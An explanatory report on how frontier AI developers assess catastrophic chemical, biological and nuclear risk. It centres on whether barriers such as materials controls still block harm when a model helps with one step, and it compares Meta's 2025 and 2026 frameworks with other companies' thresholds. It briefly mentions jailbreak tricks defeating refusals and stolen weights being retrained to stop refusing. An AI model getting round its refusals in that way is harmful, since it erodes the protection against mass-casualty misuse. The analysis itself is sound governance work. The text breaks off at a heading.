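# Checking for remaining barriers in catastrophic-risk assessment: when an AI model helps with one step but materials or procurement still block the outcome

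## What the check asks and why it is needed

Before releasing a model, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI assess whether it could help someone cause catastrophic harm. Causing such harm usually takes several steps. Someone trying to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon would need knowledge, practical skill, equipment, money and physical materials, some of which governments and suppliers control. A model might supply the knowledge without making anything else easier to get. Once tests show that a model can get someone through one step, the other-barrier check determines whether something else still prevents the catastrophe. The answer affects how the company rates the model and whom it allows to use it. Developers have no standard name for this check. The name used here is based on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which included a step to determine whether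 "other barriers" to the outcome exist.

Much of the evidence that makes this question pressing comes from biology. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for a difficult virology procedure. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The gain in success rate is smaller than that ratio may suggest; for example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 per cent of the model group would have. The institute also found models up to 90 per cent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Transformer's article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet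 lab tasks" with a model's help.

A trial of hands-on work gave a weaker result. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of molecular biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group with models did better on the full set of core tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did not test models released since then, which could help more.

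Suppose a pathway to catastrophe has four stages: learning the background science (A), obtaining a controlled input (B), completing hard laboratory work (C), and using the finished weapon (D). A new model can coach an untrained group through stage C, but the group cannot get the input. As long as the group cannot get it, the model has not made the catastrophe possible, because the group has nothing to work on at stage C. This conclusion depends entirely on the group being unable to complete stage B, which no test of the model at stage C can establish.

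### Frameworks, terms and the order of work

Developers handle such questions under a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out in advance which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if a model poses them. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) dates the first frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and by June 2025 more than a dozen had published frameworks. The frameworks leave most harms to ordinary risk management and cover cases in which a model adds something that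 existing tools do not, the damage would be vast, there is a credible way it could happen, and it would happen too fast or be too permanent to repair.

The frameworks differ in vocabulary. The terms below are close to Meta's, with examples from the four-stage case.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic outcome | The large-scale harm a developer's framework sets out to prevent | A weapon kills thousands of people |
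| Pathway | The whole chain of steps, by people and by the model, that leads to the outcome | Stages A to D |
| Threat scenario | A described way in which a given kind of actor could use a model to get through all or part of a pathway | An untrained group uses a model to complete stage C |
| Enabling capability | Something a model must be able to do for the scenario to work | Diagnosing a failed experiment at stage C |
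| Uplift | How much better an actor does with the model than with the tools available without it | Two groups in ten pass stage C with the internet alone, five in ten with the model |
| Barrier | Anything that makes a step hard to complete, such as skill, materials, equipment, money or the risk of arrest | The manual skill that stage C demands |
| Materials barrier | Difficulty in obtaining the physical inputs, including controls on their purchase | A licence requirement at stage B |
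| Other-barrier check | The inquiry, after a model proves to enable a step, into whether something else still prevents the outcome | The model works at stage C, so the assessor examines stage B |
| Risk threshold | A level of assessed risk, such as moderate, high or critical, that triggers set restrictions | A "high" rating blocks release until safeguards work |
| Mitigation | A measure the developer takes to reduce risk | The model refuses questions about stage C |
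| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the developer's own mitigations | Someone gets round the refusals and finishes the pathway |
| Re-assessment | A fresh rating after the model, its deployment, the scenario list or the outside world has changed | The licence requirement lapses and the developer rates the model again |

Assessors usually start with the harm and work back to the model. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, Meta first names the catastrophic outcomes, then writes threat scenarios that could lead to each one, with help from outside experts where needed. The scenarios separate low-skill from high-skill actors, since help that is worthless to a specialist may be decisive for a beginner. The assessors then identify the capabilities that would enable each scenario and test the model for them. Meta begins with sensitive tests meant to rule out a danger.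 If the model scores too well to rule it out, the company moves on to costlier work such as uplift studies, which compare a group attempting a task with the model to a control group using existing resources.

Meta then rates a version of the model without safeguards, so that the rating reflects the most the model could contribute. The rating determines which mitigations the company must build and test. Assessors then judge the residual risk, and senior staff decide on deployment. The check for other barriers belongs between the capability tests and the final rating. Meta's 2025 framework made this check a formal step. Under the looser 2026 version, the company "may take into account" other barriers, such as access to restricted materials and laboratory facilities.

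### Capability thresholds and outcome-based thresholds

How much the check matters depends on whether a developer uses a capability threshold or an outcome-based one. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, for example whether it can troubleshoot stage C as well as a specialist. An outcome-based threshold concerns the harm a model would make possible, for example whether an untrained group with the model could get from stage A to the end of stage D.

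Capability thresholds are more common than risk thresholds, largely because developers can measure capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Ideally, a company would limit risk directly, for example by requiring that a model raise the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage by no more than a stated number of percentage points. Aviation regulators do something similar. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. But regulators have a long record of flights to draw on, and AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. The paper therefore recommends that companies set limits on risk, use them to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and rely mainly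 on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

That arrangement accounts for the materials barrier implicitly, when the capability threshold is set. Whoever sets the threshold must have some view of stage B, because a given skill at stage C is more dangerous when the input is easy to buy. An assessor can then apply the threshold without thinking about stage B, by checking only whether the model troubleshoots at the specified level. If the input becomes easier to buy two years later, the threshold stays the same until someone remembers the assumption behind it.

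An outcome-based threshold requires the assessor to consider stage B each time. Meta said in 2025 that it took this approach to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". If the pathway stops at stage B, a model that performs perfectly at stage C has not brought about the outcome. Meta likewise concluded that completing a threat scenario does not prove that the catastrophe can happen.

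In practice the two kinds of threshold overlap. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) collects the biological thresholds that the Forum's members had in May 2025, and several of those called capability thresholds mention a real-world result. OpenAI's "high" level, for example, required assistance that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. On a strict reading, a model that helps only at stage C does not meet that description while stage B still blocks the novice, so this threshold also raises the question of other barriers, though less explicitly. The paper warns that information alone may not get an actor past practical requirements such as laboratory access and dangerous materials. It therefore advises treating the common threshold, significant help to non-experts, mainly as a trigger for further assessment or safeguards.

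Outcome-based thresholds are harder to apply consistently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Two assessors who agree on a model's score at stage C may still disagree about how hard the input is to get, and rerunning the test will not settle the disagreement. Capability thresholds can instead fail by losing their connection to harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company partial credit for that definition but objected that its capability thresholds had no explicit link to it.

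### Outside barriers and the developer's own mitigations

An assessor should distinguish between a licence requirement at stage B and a model's refusal at stage C, even though both may stop the same group. The refusal is a mitigation that the developer designs and can test and strengthen. The licence requirement is an outside barrier that exists regardless of what the developer does, and other people can weaken it without telling the developer.

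*Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025) lists measures that OpenAI takes itself, including training models to refuse or limit dangerous answers, monitoring for suspicious use, suspending accounts, and securing the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. OpenAI also calls for stronger defences outside AI models, such as better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and earlier detection of new pathogens. It can argue for those defences and help fund them, but it cannot put them in place alone. OpenAI describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, and adds that such barriers "are not absolute".

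The two protections also fail under different conditions. Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them after an open release, can retrain the model until it stops refusing, while the licence requirement at stage B still applies. But a developer cannot recall published weights, so a barrier that justified the release has to hold for as long as copies circulate.

Distinguishing outside barriers from refusals also matters for the rating. Where a company rates the model before mitigations, as Meta does, an outside barrier can lower the rating, but refusals count only later, when the company judges residual risk. If the rating is lower, the company may never build the mitigations that a higher one would have required. If the barrier at stage B then disappears, the model will already be in use without either protection.

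### The two errors

An assessor who ignores a real barrier restricts a useful model unnecessarily. The loss can be considerable, because the skills that would help at stage C also help people develop vaccines and drugs. The error is clearest for nuclear weapons, where Meta considers the strong bottleneck to be access to materials rather than expert information of the kind a model could provide. A developer that withheld a model only because of its knowledge of the physics would therefore lose substantial benefits while reducing the risk very little.

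The opposite error is to trust a weak barrier and release a dangerous model. Even a barrier that stops most groups can be too weak. Suppose stage B lets a few groups through, and the model doubles the share of those that then succeed at stage C. Other things being equal, the number that complete the pathway also doubles. The barrier keeps the total low, but it does not cancel the model's contribution. Whether the new total is tolerable depends on how many groups try and how much harm each success would do.

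These mistakes are not equally easy to undo. A company can release a withheld model a year later, but the outcomes in a frontier framework are included partly because they would be irreversible. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before relying on a barrier, but not to disregard barriers whenever any doubt remains. Some doubt always will, so under that rule a capability threshold would give the same result with less effort.

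The International AI Safety Report 2026, in the summary reproduced by the blog barnoldlaw (2026), says it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still constrain people who seek biological or chemical weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. OpenAI conceded that its biological assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about the pathway, and chose to prepare safeguards before those assumptions could be settled.

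## Meta's written procedure and its 2026 revision

In February 2025, Meta required its staff to check for remaining barriers before finalizing the rating of any model that seemed to belong in the most dangerous class. In April 2026, it replaced its rules with a version that largely leaves the matter to assessors' discretion. A barrier can now lower a model's rating by more than before, or not at all.

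### The procedure of February 2025

Meta used three risk thresholds. A Moderate model would not give significant uplift towards any threat scenario, and Meta could release it. A High model would give significant uplift without enabling anyone to complete a scenario. Meta would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk to Moderate. A Critical model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model, and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta would then stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. Meta set no figure for "significant" uplift because it considered the science of evaluation too immature. Senior staff would decide, with advice from experts.

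Testers would begin by checking whether a model had all the enabling capabilities for a scenario. If it did, they would go on to test whether it uniquely enabled that scenario. If it appeared to, Meta would pause development and take four steps:

1. Apply mitigations to bring the risk down to Moderate, as far as possible.
2. Run a threat-modelling exercise, in which staff and outside experts work out how someone could use the model to cause the harm, and look for other barriers to the catastrophic outcome.
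3. If other barriers exist, add them to the framework as new threat scenarios, repeat the assessment and give the model the rating that results.
4. If no other barriers exist, keep looking for mitigations and do not develop the model further until adequate ones are available.

Turning a barrier into a threat scenario lets the company test whether a barrier that held before the model existed still holds, rather than assume that it does. If the barrier is the difficulty of getting a controlled input at stage B, the new scenario would describe an untrained group trying to get that input with the model's help. Testers could then find out whether the model made a difference.

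Meta said that if the barrier held, the model could move from Critical to High. Developers could then resume work on it, but the company still could not release it without mitigations. The High threshold covered any model that greatly improved performance on a task needed for the outcome, so a model that was excellent at stage C would meet it even if nobody could ever get the input.

The written rules did not fully explain how the rating would drop. A model was Critical if it uniquely enabled one scenario, and adding a second scenario does not change its performance on the first. A model that gets the group through stage C would therefore stay Critical even if it were useless at stage B. To lower the rating, Meta would also have to decide that completing stage C was no longer enough to count, or merge stages B and C into a single scenario. Meta presumably intended to do one of these, but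 the framework includes neither.

Meta was also inconsistent about when the search for barriers should start. In the table of thresholds, it started as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario. Elsewhere in the framework, it followed a Critical rating, which Meta would give only if mitigations had failed. On that reading, a model with effective refusals would never go through the search, so Meta would know nothing about the outside barriers if someone later bypassed the refusals. Meta could also avoid a Critical rating by planning a narrower deployment, because the rating depended on whether it could mitigate the risk in its proposed deployment.

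### Whether a scenario is necessary or sufficient

Meta described a threat scenario both as an "essential part" of the pathway and as "potentially sufficient" to produce the outcome. If stage C is essential, nobody can cause the catastrophe without completing it, whereas if it is sufficient, anyone who completes it can cause the catastrophe. If both were strictly true, searching for another barrier would be pointless, because there would never be one to find.

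The word "potentially" makes the two claims compatible. On this reading, Meta provisionally treats success at stage C as sufficient for the catastrophe by assuming that no other barriers remain. It then pauses and looks for other barriers to check whether that assumption was too pessimistic.

The claim that a scenario is essential is more problematic, because Meta drew a strong conclusion from it. Meta reasoned that if a model did not uniquely enable a scenario, nobody could use the model to bring about the outcome, because an essential part of the pathway was still a barrier. This follows only if every route to the outcome passes through that part. If a group can complete stage E instead of stage C, a model that is useless at C may still be very good at E. To rule out the outcome, an assessor has to find a blocked stage on every route.

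Some of Meta's scenarios were alternatives to each other. For skilled and well-resourced groups seeking a high-impact biological weapon, the company listed one scenario in which they procure an agent and scale up its production, and another in which they upgrade a less dangerous agent. A group needs only one of these to succeed, so neither is essential. The faulty reasoning had a limited effect in practice because enabling any listed scenario was enough for a Critical rating. A model that did not enable one alternative could still be rated Critical for enabling the other. The reasoning mattered more for routes Meta had not listed.

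### When a step is no longer a barrier

A model can fail to uniquely enable a scenario because the group cannot complete the stage even with the model's help, so the stage is still a barrier. It can also fail to do so because the group may already be able to complete the stage with other tools, which means the stage is not a barrier. Meta's conclusion that the outcome remained out of reach fits only the first case.

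Meta included a catastrophic outcome only if it was "net new", meaning that existing tools and resources could not already produce it at the stated scale, for the stated cost or by the stated kind of actor. So for every outcome on the list, something must be stopping a group from completing the whole pathway.

But the obstacle may be at a different stage from the one Meta is testing. Suppose existing tools can already get an untrained group through stage C, and the group lacks only the input at stage B. The outcome is net new because the group cannot yet cause it. A new model adds nothing at stage C, so it does not uniquely enable the scenario, and by Meta's reasoning stage C is still a barrier, although the only actual barrier is stage B. If the new model also makes the input easier to get, the catastrophe may become possible without the test at stage C detecting the change.

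The "net new" criterion would solve this problem if each scenario covered the whole pathway. Anyone who could complete such a scenario without the model could already cause the catastrophe, so the outcome would not be net new. But in 2025 Meta described its scenarios as covering only part of the pathway, and the criterion does not solve the problem for those.

The criterion also depends on what counts as an existing tool. In 2025, Meta did not exclude AI models from this category, and its definition of an uplift study gave the control group access to "existing AI models". Each new model can therefore raise the baseline against which the company judges the next one. Suppose 20 per cent of untrained groups pass stage C with the internet alone, and four successive models raise the figure to 28, 36, 44 and 52 per cent. Each model adds eight percentage points over what was available before, which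 assessors might not consider significant, but the fourth model's users are 32 points ahead of groups without AI. If earlier models eventually made the whole outcome achievable, it would no longer be net new, and Meta could remove it from the list.

The 2026 version partly fixes this. Meta now asks whether someone could already produce the outcome with existing tools but "without access to general-purpose AI", so progress in AI cannot by itself take an outcome off the list. However, Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group has access to existing AI models, so such a study would still measure only what the newest model adds.

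### Objections to "uniquely enable"

Three days after Meta released its 2025 framework, the Center for AI Policy objected in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear. The group, which wanted binding safety evaluations in the United States, asked whether a model would still count if another model could enable the same scenario, and what would happen if a small team of human experts could design the weapon without AI.

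Meta's scenarios specify the kind of actor involved, and an untrained group may not be able to complete stage C even though specialists can. A model that gets the untrained group through that stage would still uniquely enable the group's scenario, unless the group could easily recruit a specialist.

The question about other models is harder for Meta because its definition referred to "this particular model". If two models are equally capable and equally available, neither uniquely enables anything. The best defence of this wording is that withholding a model achieves little when people can get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum made a broader case for thresholds of this kind in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It described them as an attempt to allow for the fact that the same AI can be used for good and bad ends, and warned that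 capability thresholds alone may not reflect how people would use a system after its release.

This defence works only while the other model remains available on similar terms. Its developer might withdraw it or add better safeguards, whereas Meta could not recall a model whose weights it had published. If two companies are about to release equally capable models, each could also point to the other's model to show that its own was not unique, and both could go ahead with a release that neither could have justified alone.

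The Center for AI Policy also objected to the requirement that a model have all the enabling capabilities for a scenario, arguing that a model that helped with one important step could escape the mitigations it needed. The objection is only partly right, because the requirement applied to the initial screening for a Critical rating, and a model that gave significant uplift on a key task could still be rated High. But Meta used its early tests to decide which models needed closer study. A model with two of three necessary capabilities might therefore never reach the uplift study that would have shown it to be High, even if its users could supply the third.

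A separate objection is that the definitions may not distinguish High from Critical. A net new outcome can be one that is impossible at a given cost, so any saving might count as enabling a new scenario. Suppose an untrained group now needs $300,000 to complete stage C, and a model reduces this to $200,000. That looks like uplift, which would make the model High. But the model also makes stage C possible for a group with only $200,000, which looks like uniquely enabling a scenario for that group. If every saving counted this way, all High models would be Critical.

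Meta can reply that only the scenarios on its list count, and that assessors cannot add new ones to fit a result. If the listed scenario has an untrained group completing stage C for less than $100,000, the model that reduces the cost to $200,000 gives uplift but does not enable the scenario, whereas one that reduced it to $90,000 would. This reply works if the scenarios contain limits that precise, but the published ones do not. In its cyberattack scenarios, for example, Meta referred to costs "significantly less" than those of black-market services. The company withheld the detailed steps for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how precise the limits are.

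### What changed in April 2026

Meta called the second version "more rigorous" when announcing it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and in one important respect it is. Meta now rates a model High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in the outcome. A factor can be material without being the only one, so an equally capable rival no longer rules out a High rating. Meta also changed "would" to "could", so assessors can give a High rating without showing that the model will make the difference.

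"Uniquely enable" survives only in the Critical threshold. Meta now rates a model Critical in either of two situations:

- Continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, for instance because someone might steal the weights.
- Deploying the model could uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment.

The revision largely resolves the objection about the line between High and Critical. The distinction now depends less on how much the model contributes and more on whether the danger arises before deployment or is hard to mitigate.

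The 2026 revision removes the four steps. Staff no longer have to search for other barriers or pause development while they do so, and no rule covers how finding one would affect the rating. Meta still holds a threat-modelling exercise when a model is likely to contribute substantially to a scenario, but its stated purpose is to identify new outcomes and scenarios. Assessors may still weigh other barriers, under a sentence almost unchanged from the 2025 framework, where it supplemented the compulsory search.

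Meta does not mention the removal of the four steps in the change log at the end of the framework. The log lists the new name, the switch to "substantially contribute", the revised thresholds, the added risk areas, the new arrangements for governance and transparency, and the new definition of frontier AI, including the amount of computing that brings a model within it. The omission is significant because Meta promises in the framework to justify its modifications in the change log. The April announcement does not mention the removal either.

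The new approach to scenarios may explain the decision. Meta says its scenarios now "endeavor to simulate and measure the end-to-end pathways", whereas in 2025 they covered an essential part. If a scenario includes every stage, assessors will find a barrier at any stage as they work through it, and a separate search afterwards adds little. Meta has also dropped the claim that failing one scenario rules out the outcome, and acknowledges that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

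However, some of the published scenarios fall well short of this aim. One of the chemical and biological scenarios ends when a small, unskilled group has the scientific capabilities to succeed at complex laboratory work. It does not cover getting the materials or using the finished weapon. A test based on it could show that a model helps at stage C, but would provide no information about stage B. The old search for barriers would still be useful for scenarios like this one.

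Meta still considers barriers when it designs tests, and now tries to identify the bottlenecks that a model might remove. For cyberattacks, one of the harder tests is whether the model can automate any step that currently holds attackers back. In chemistry and biology, the company compares models with human experts, where possible, to judge whether the models perform well enough to remove an existing bottleneck. These tests are a sensible way to find out which barriers a model weakens, but they provide much less information about the barriers it leaves in place, because a comparison with experts measures knowledge and skill rather than access to materials.

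Meta has also kept something like the 2025 pause for models that might help with cyberattacks. If a model does well enough on simple hacking challenges, Meta provisionally rates it High and delays deployment until testers have tried it on more realistic ones. The rules for chemical and biological risks have no such provisional rating.

### Working with mitigations

According to the change log, Meta changed the measure for Critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for High models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than these labels make it look, and the main loss is the automatic initial pause. Under the 2025 rules, Meta could already release a High model once mitigations had reduced the risk to Moderate, and could resume work on a Critical model once it found adequate mitigations. Under the 2026 rules, it must also implement and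 validate mitigations before deploying a High or Critical model, and may continue developing a Critical model only if the catastrophic risk is within acceptable levels.

Much now depends on how well the mitigations have to work. For chemical and biological risks, Meta requires strong evidence that they can withstand attempts to get round them. For example, it says that on one set of dangerous biology questions, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, or at least 40 per cent when users try the usual tricks to defeat refusals. A model that only just met this standard could give unsafe answers to three in five of the questions asked with such tricks. Meta says it may set a higher standard where the risk is greater.

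Whether that failure rate is tolerable depends partly on whether the people who get unsafe answers can also obtain the input at stage B. The answers may do little harm without that input, but if people can get it, the refusals are the main protection, and they fail most of the time against a determined user. So an assessor who accepts a standard like this one may be relying on a materials barrier without having examined it.

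### Later versions

Meta promises to review its framework at least once a year. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) applies the April version to the Muse Spark model, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* uses a framework of the same name for an updated model. But in October 2026, Meta launched two more capable models and cited a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). The announcement doesn't describe that framework's thresholds or how they differ from the April rules.

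Meta appears to have kept at least some of the ratings after the name change. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Meta could not rule out a High rating for chemical and biological misuse before it added safeguards, and judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower with them in place. That fits the April approach of rating a model before and after mitigations, but it does not show whether Meta again requires a search for other barriers.

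### One case under both versions

In the earlier example, the untrained group cannot get the controlled input at stage B, and the model can coach it through stage C. We also assume that no other tool would get the group through stage C, and that Meta's refusals are too easy to defeat in its planned deployment.

Under the 2025 rules, Meta pauses development and improves the model's refusals as far as it can. Its experts then identify stage B as a barrier and add a scenario in which the group tries to get the input with the model's help. Tests show that the model does not help, so Meta can lower the rating from Critical to High. Development resumes, but the public cannot use the model. If the model had also enabled the group to complete stage B, Meta would have had to look for another barrier, perhaps at stage D, or halt development.

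Under the 2026 rules, the result depends on where the scenario ends. If it ends at stage C, the model is Critical because it uniquely enables the scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Assessors don't have to examine stage B. If they do, no rule requires them to lower the rating, although they may choose to take the barrier into account.

If the scenario runs from stage A to stage D, assessors could rate the model either Moderate or Critical. They might decide that it is not a material factor in an outcome that cannot happen and rate it Moderate, which would let Meta deploy it without any specific protection against this scenario. Or they might decide that it would be decisive for any group that did get the input, and rate it Critical. Meta's definition of "substantially contribute" is compatible with either view.

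The table gives the results for this case and three variations on it.

| Situation | 2025 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stage B blocks the group; refusals are inadequate | High: development continues, no release | Critical if the scenario ends at stage C, unless assessors count stage B; anything from Moderate to Critical if it covers stages A to D |
| Stage B blocks the group; refusals work well | Release once the risk is down to Moderate | If rated High, deploy once Meta has validated the refusals; if rated Moderate, deploy without them |
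| The group can easily get through stages B and D; refusals are inadequate | Critical: development stops | Critical: no deployment, and development only if the risk is acceptable |
| Stage B blocks the group; an existing model is just as good at stage C | Moderate, if assessors compare the model with existing AI: release | High if assessors compare it with tools other than AI and do not count stage B; possibly Moderate otherwise |

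The two versions agree most closely when there is no outside barrier. When there is one, the 2025 procedure lowers the rating by only one level and still prevents release without mitigations. The 2026 rules set no such limit, so a barrier that assessors choose to count could lower a model's rating from Critical to Moderate. But Meta now promises that each major release will come with a published report justifying the ratings before and after mitigations. If a materials barrier has lowered a rating, Meta should use that report to identify the barrier and give its evidence that the barrier will hold.

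## How other developers take remaining barriers into account

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI generally treat outside barriers less formally than Meta did in its 2025 procedure. A barrier can affect whether a model meets their thresholds, how assessors interpret test results, or which dangers a company tests for. Google DeepMind and Microsoft leave the most room for a barrier to lower a rating. OpenAI and Anthropic have been more cautious in practice. In 2025, each applied stronger safeguards to a model without showing that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

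### What the thresholds require

The Frontier Model Forum observed in 2025 that developers' biosafety thresholds were mostly slight variations on the same one. The variations matter when a model can get a group through one stage but another still blocks the group.

OpenAI and Amazon both set their thresholds by what a model would enable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model reaches the High level if it enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI still called this version the foundation of its approach in 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal requirements. The threshold in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is expert-level instruction that would let someone without specialist knowledge "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear).

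On a strict reading, neither threshold covers a model that is useful only at stage C. Amazon's is harder to meet because the group must also be able to use the weapon at stage D, and must be able to do all of this reliably. OpenAI's High level extends only to creating the threat, so a barrier at stage D would not keep a model below it.

Neither company says how many people a model has to enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the High level could refer to 0.01 per cent of novices or to all of them. This omission matters most when a barrier stops most groups but not all. If stage B stops 99 groups in 100 and the model gets the remaining group through stage C, the model has enabled 1 per cent of groups. OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether that is enough for a High rating. Amazon's word "reliably" suggests a larger share, but its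 framework gives no figure.

For known weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a lower threshold than enablement. A model meets it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The wording covers the whole pathway, including acquisition, since a group might obtain a finished weapon instead of making one. But a model can help with a project that later fails for other reasons, so assessors could disagree about whether excellent coaching at stage C counts as significant help if the group cannot get the input. Meta's "substantially contribute" leaves room for the same disagreement.

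Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons, meaning those that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates, which without the model would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It therefore assumes in advance that expertise is the main obstacle and that the team can pay for most other things it needs. A materials barrier could still keep a model below the threshold, because the team must be able to get from designing the agent to releasing it. But an assessor who relied on such a barrier would have to explain why such a well-funded team could not overcome it.

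Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has four levels for CBRN weapons:

- Low: the model refuses to answer, or gives only information that is already public.
- Medium: it gives some help to someone with PhD-level education who is developing a known threat.
- High: it gives meaningful uplift to such an expert in developing and delivering a novel threat, or to someone with a general scientific education in developing and delivering a known one.
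- Critical: it gives an expert meaningful uplift in developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person developing and delivering a known one.

Microsoft's High and Critical levels mostly cover delivery as well as development, but they measure how much a model improves someone's chances, not whether that person could complete every step. A model that makes one stage far easier has lowered a barrier even if another stage is as hard as before. Based on the wording alone, a materials barrier would do little to lower a Microsoft rating.

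The critical capability level in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the threshold that depends most directly on outside barriers. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the harm an attack would do multiplied by its probability, so a barrier reduces it even when the model's test scores stay the same.

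Suppose 1,000 groups attempt the pathway, only stage B (getting the input) and stage C are difficult, and each success would kill 1,000 people. A model raises the success rate at stage C from 10 to 40 per cent. If one group in ten can get the input, 100 groups reach stage C and the model adds 30 successes, or 30,000 expected deaths. If only one group in 10,000 can get it, the model adds 30 expected deaths.

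Google DeepMind also has a lower, "tracked" level for a material risk of attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. A barrier could therefore move a model from the critical level to the tracked level. The company would still have to judge the residual risk acceptable before releasing the model, but it would not need the safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) that it requires at the critical level.

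### How assessors interpret the results

Microsoft's thresholds leave little room for a materials barrier, but its assessors can take one into account before assigning a risk level. Microsoft allows them to combine test results with "risk factors external to the model", including "societal and institutional factors that can impact whether and how a hazard materializes". Controls on the sale of dangerous materials qualify. Taking these controls into account could matter a lot, since Microsoft may deploy a model rated Medium with ordinary safeguards, while one rated High needs further review and mitigations.

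Microsoft does not say how strong the evidence for a barrier must be or how far a barrier can lower a rating, though it acknowledges that the field needs better methods for weighing such factors. It also has assessors consider "potential system-level mitigations" in the same exercise, even though the result is supposed to be a rating before mitigations. If they count both a licence requirement at stage B and a filter that Microsoft plans to add at stage C, the rating will understate what the model could do for someone who removed the filter.

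When judging residual risk, Google DeepMind may also consider outside evidence of how often people have tried to misuse models at the same level and how much harm resulted. Few attempts could justify weaker mitigations. This is reasonable if people seldom try because the pathway is too hard. However, a record from before the model's release mostly reflects how hard the pathway was without it. If people used to give up because stage C was beyond them, the record would poorly predict what they will do once a model can guide them through it.

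The estimates behind the expected-harm threshold are also rough. Google DeepMind says in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* that it identified scenarios using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It calls its harm estimates "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are so scarce, and uses them to indicate orders of magnitude and set priorities. In the example above, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether one group in ten or one in 10,000 can get the input, so assessors who have to guess that number can reach very different ratings from the same test results.

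Amazon's approach is clearer because its researchers have published detailed criteria. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to plan attacks with a model or with internet search alone. Experts then graded each stage of the plans, including the acquisition of resources, without knowing which plans had involved the model.

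One criterion is material uplift, which a model can show at a single stage. The improvement must be statistically significant, be at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to improve an existing plan. On this criterion alone, a large improvement at stage C would count even if stage B remained blocked.

A separate criterion covers the whole pathway. The experts estimate how likely each plan is to deliver a weapon and to cause mass casualties, and the average estimates must exceed thresholds based on how often known real-world attempts have succeeded. An expert who thinks a required input is almost impossible to obtain should give a low probability, however good the laboratory instructions are. Gupta and colleagues find uplift overall only if a model meets all the criteria, so a strong enough barrier can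 prevent that finding.

The model gave expert-quality instruction often enough to meet that criterion for all four types of weapon, so a threshold based only on the quality of instruction would have flagged all four. But only its radiological results met both the uplift and the whole-pathway criteria. Amazon added safeguards and tested the model again before wider release.

The whole-pathway criterion depends on the experts being right about untested barriers. No one carried out the plans, so no one found out whether a supplier would have refused an order. The experts' estimates of acquisition are informed opinions about the plans. A team that relied on them to dismiss a danger would need independent evidence about the controls.

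### Which dangers and steps companies examine

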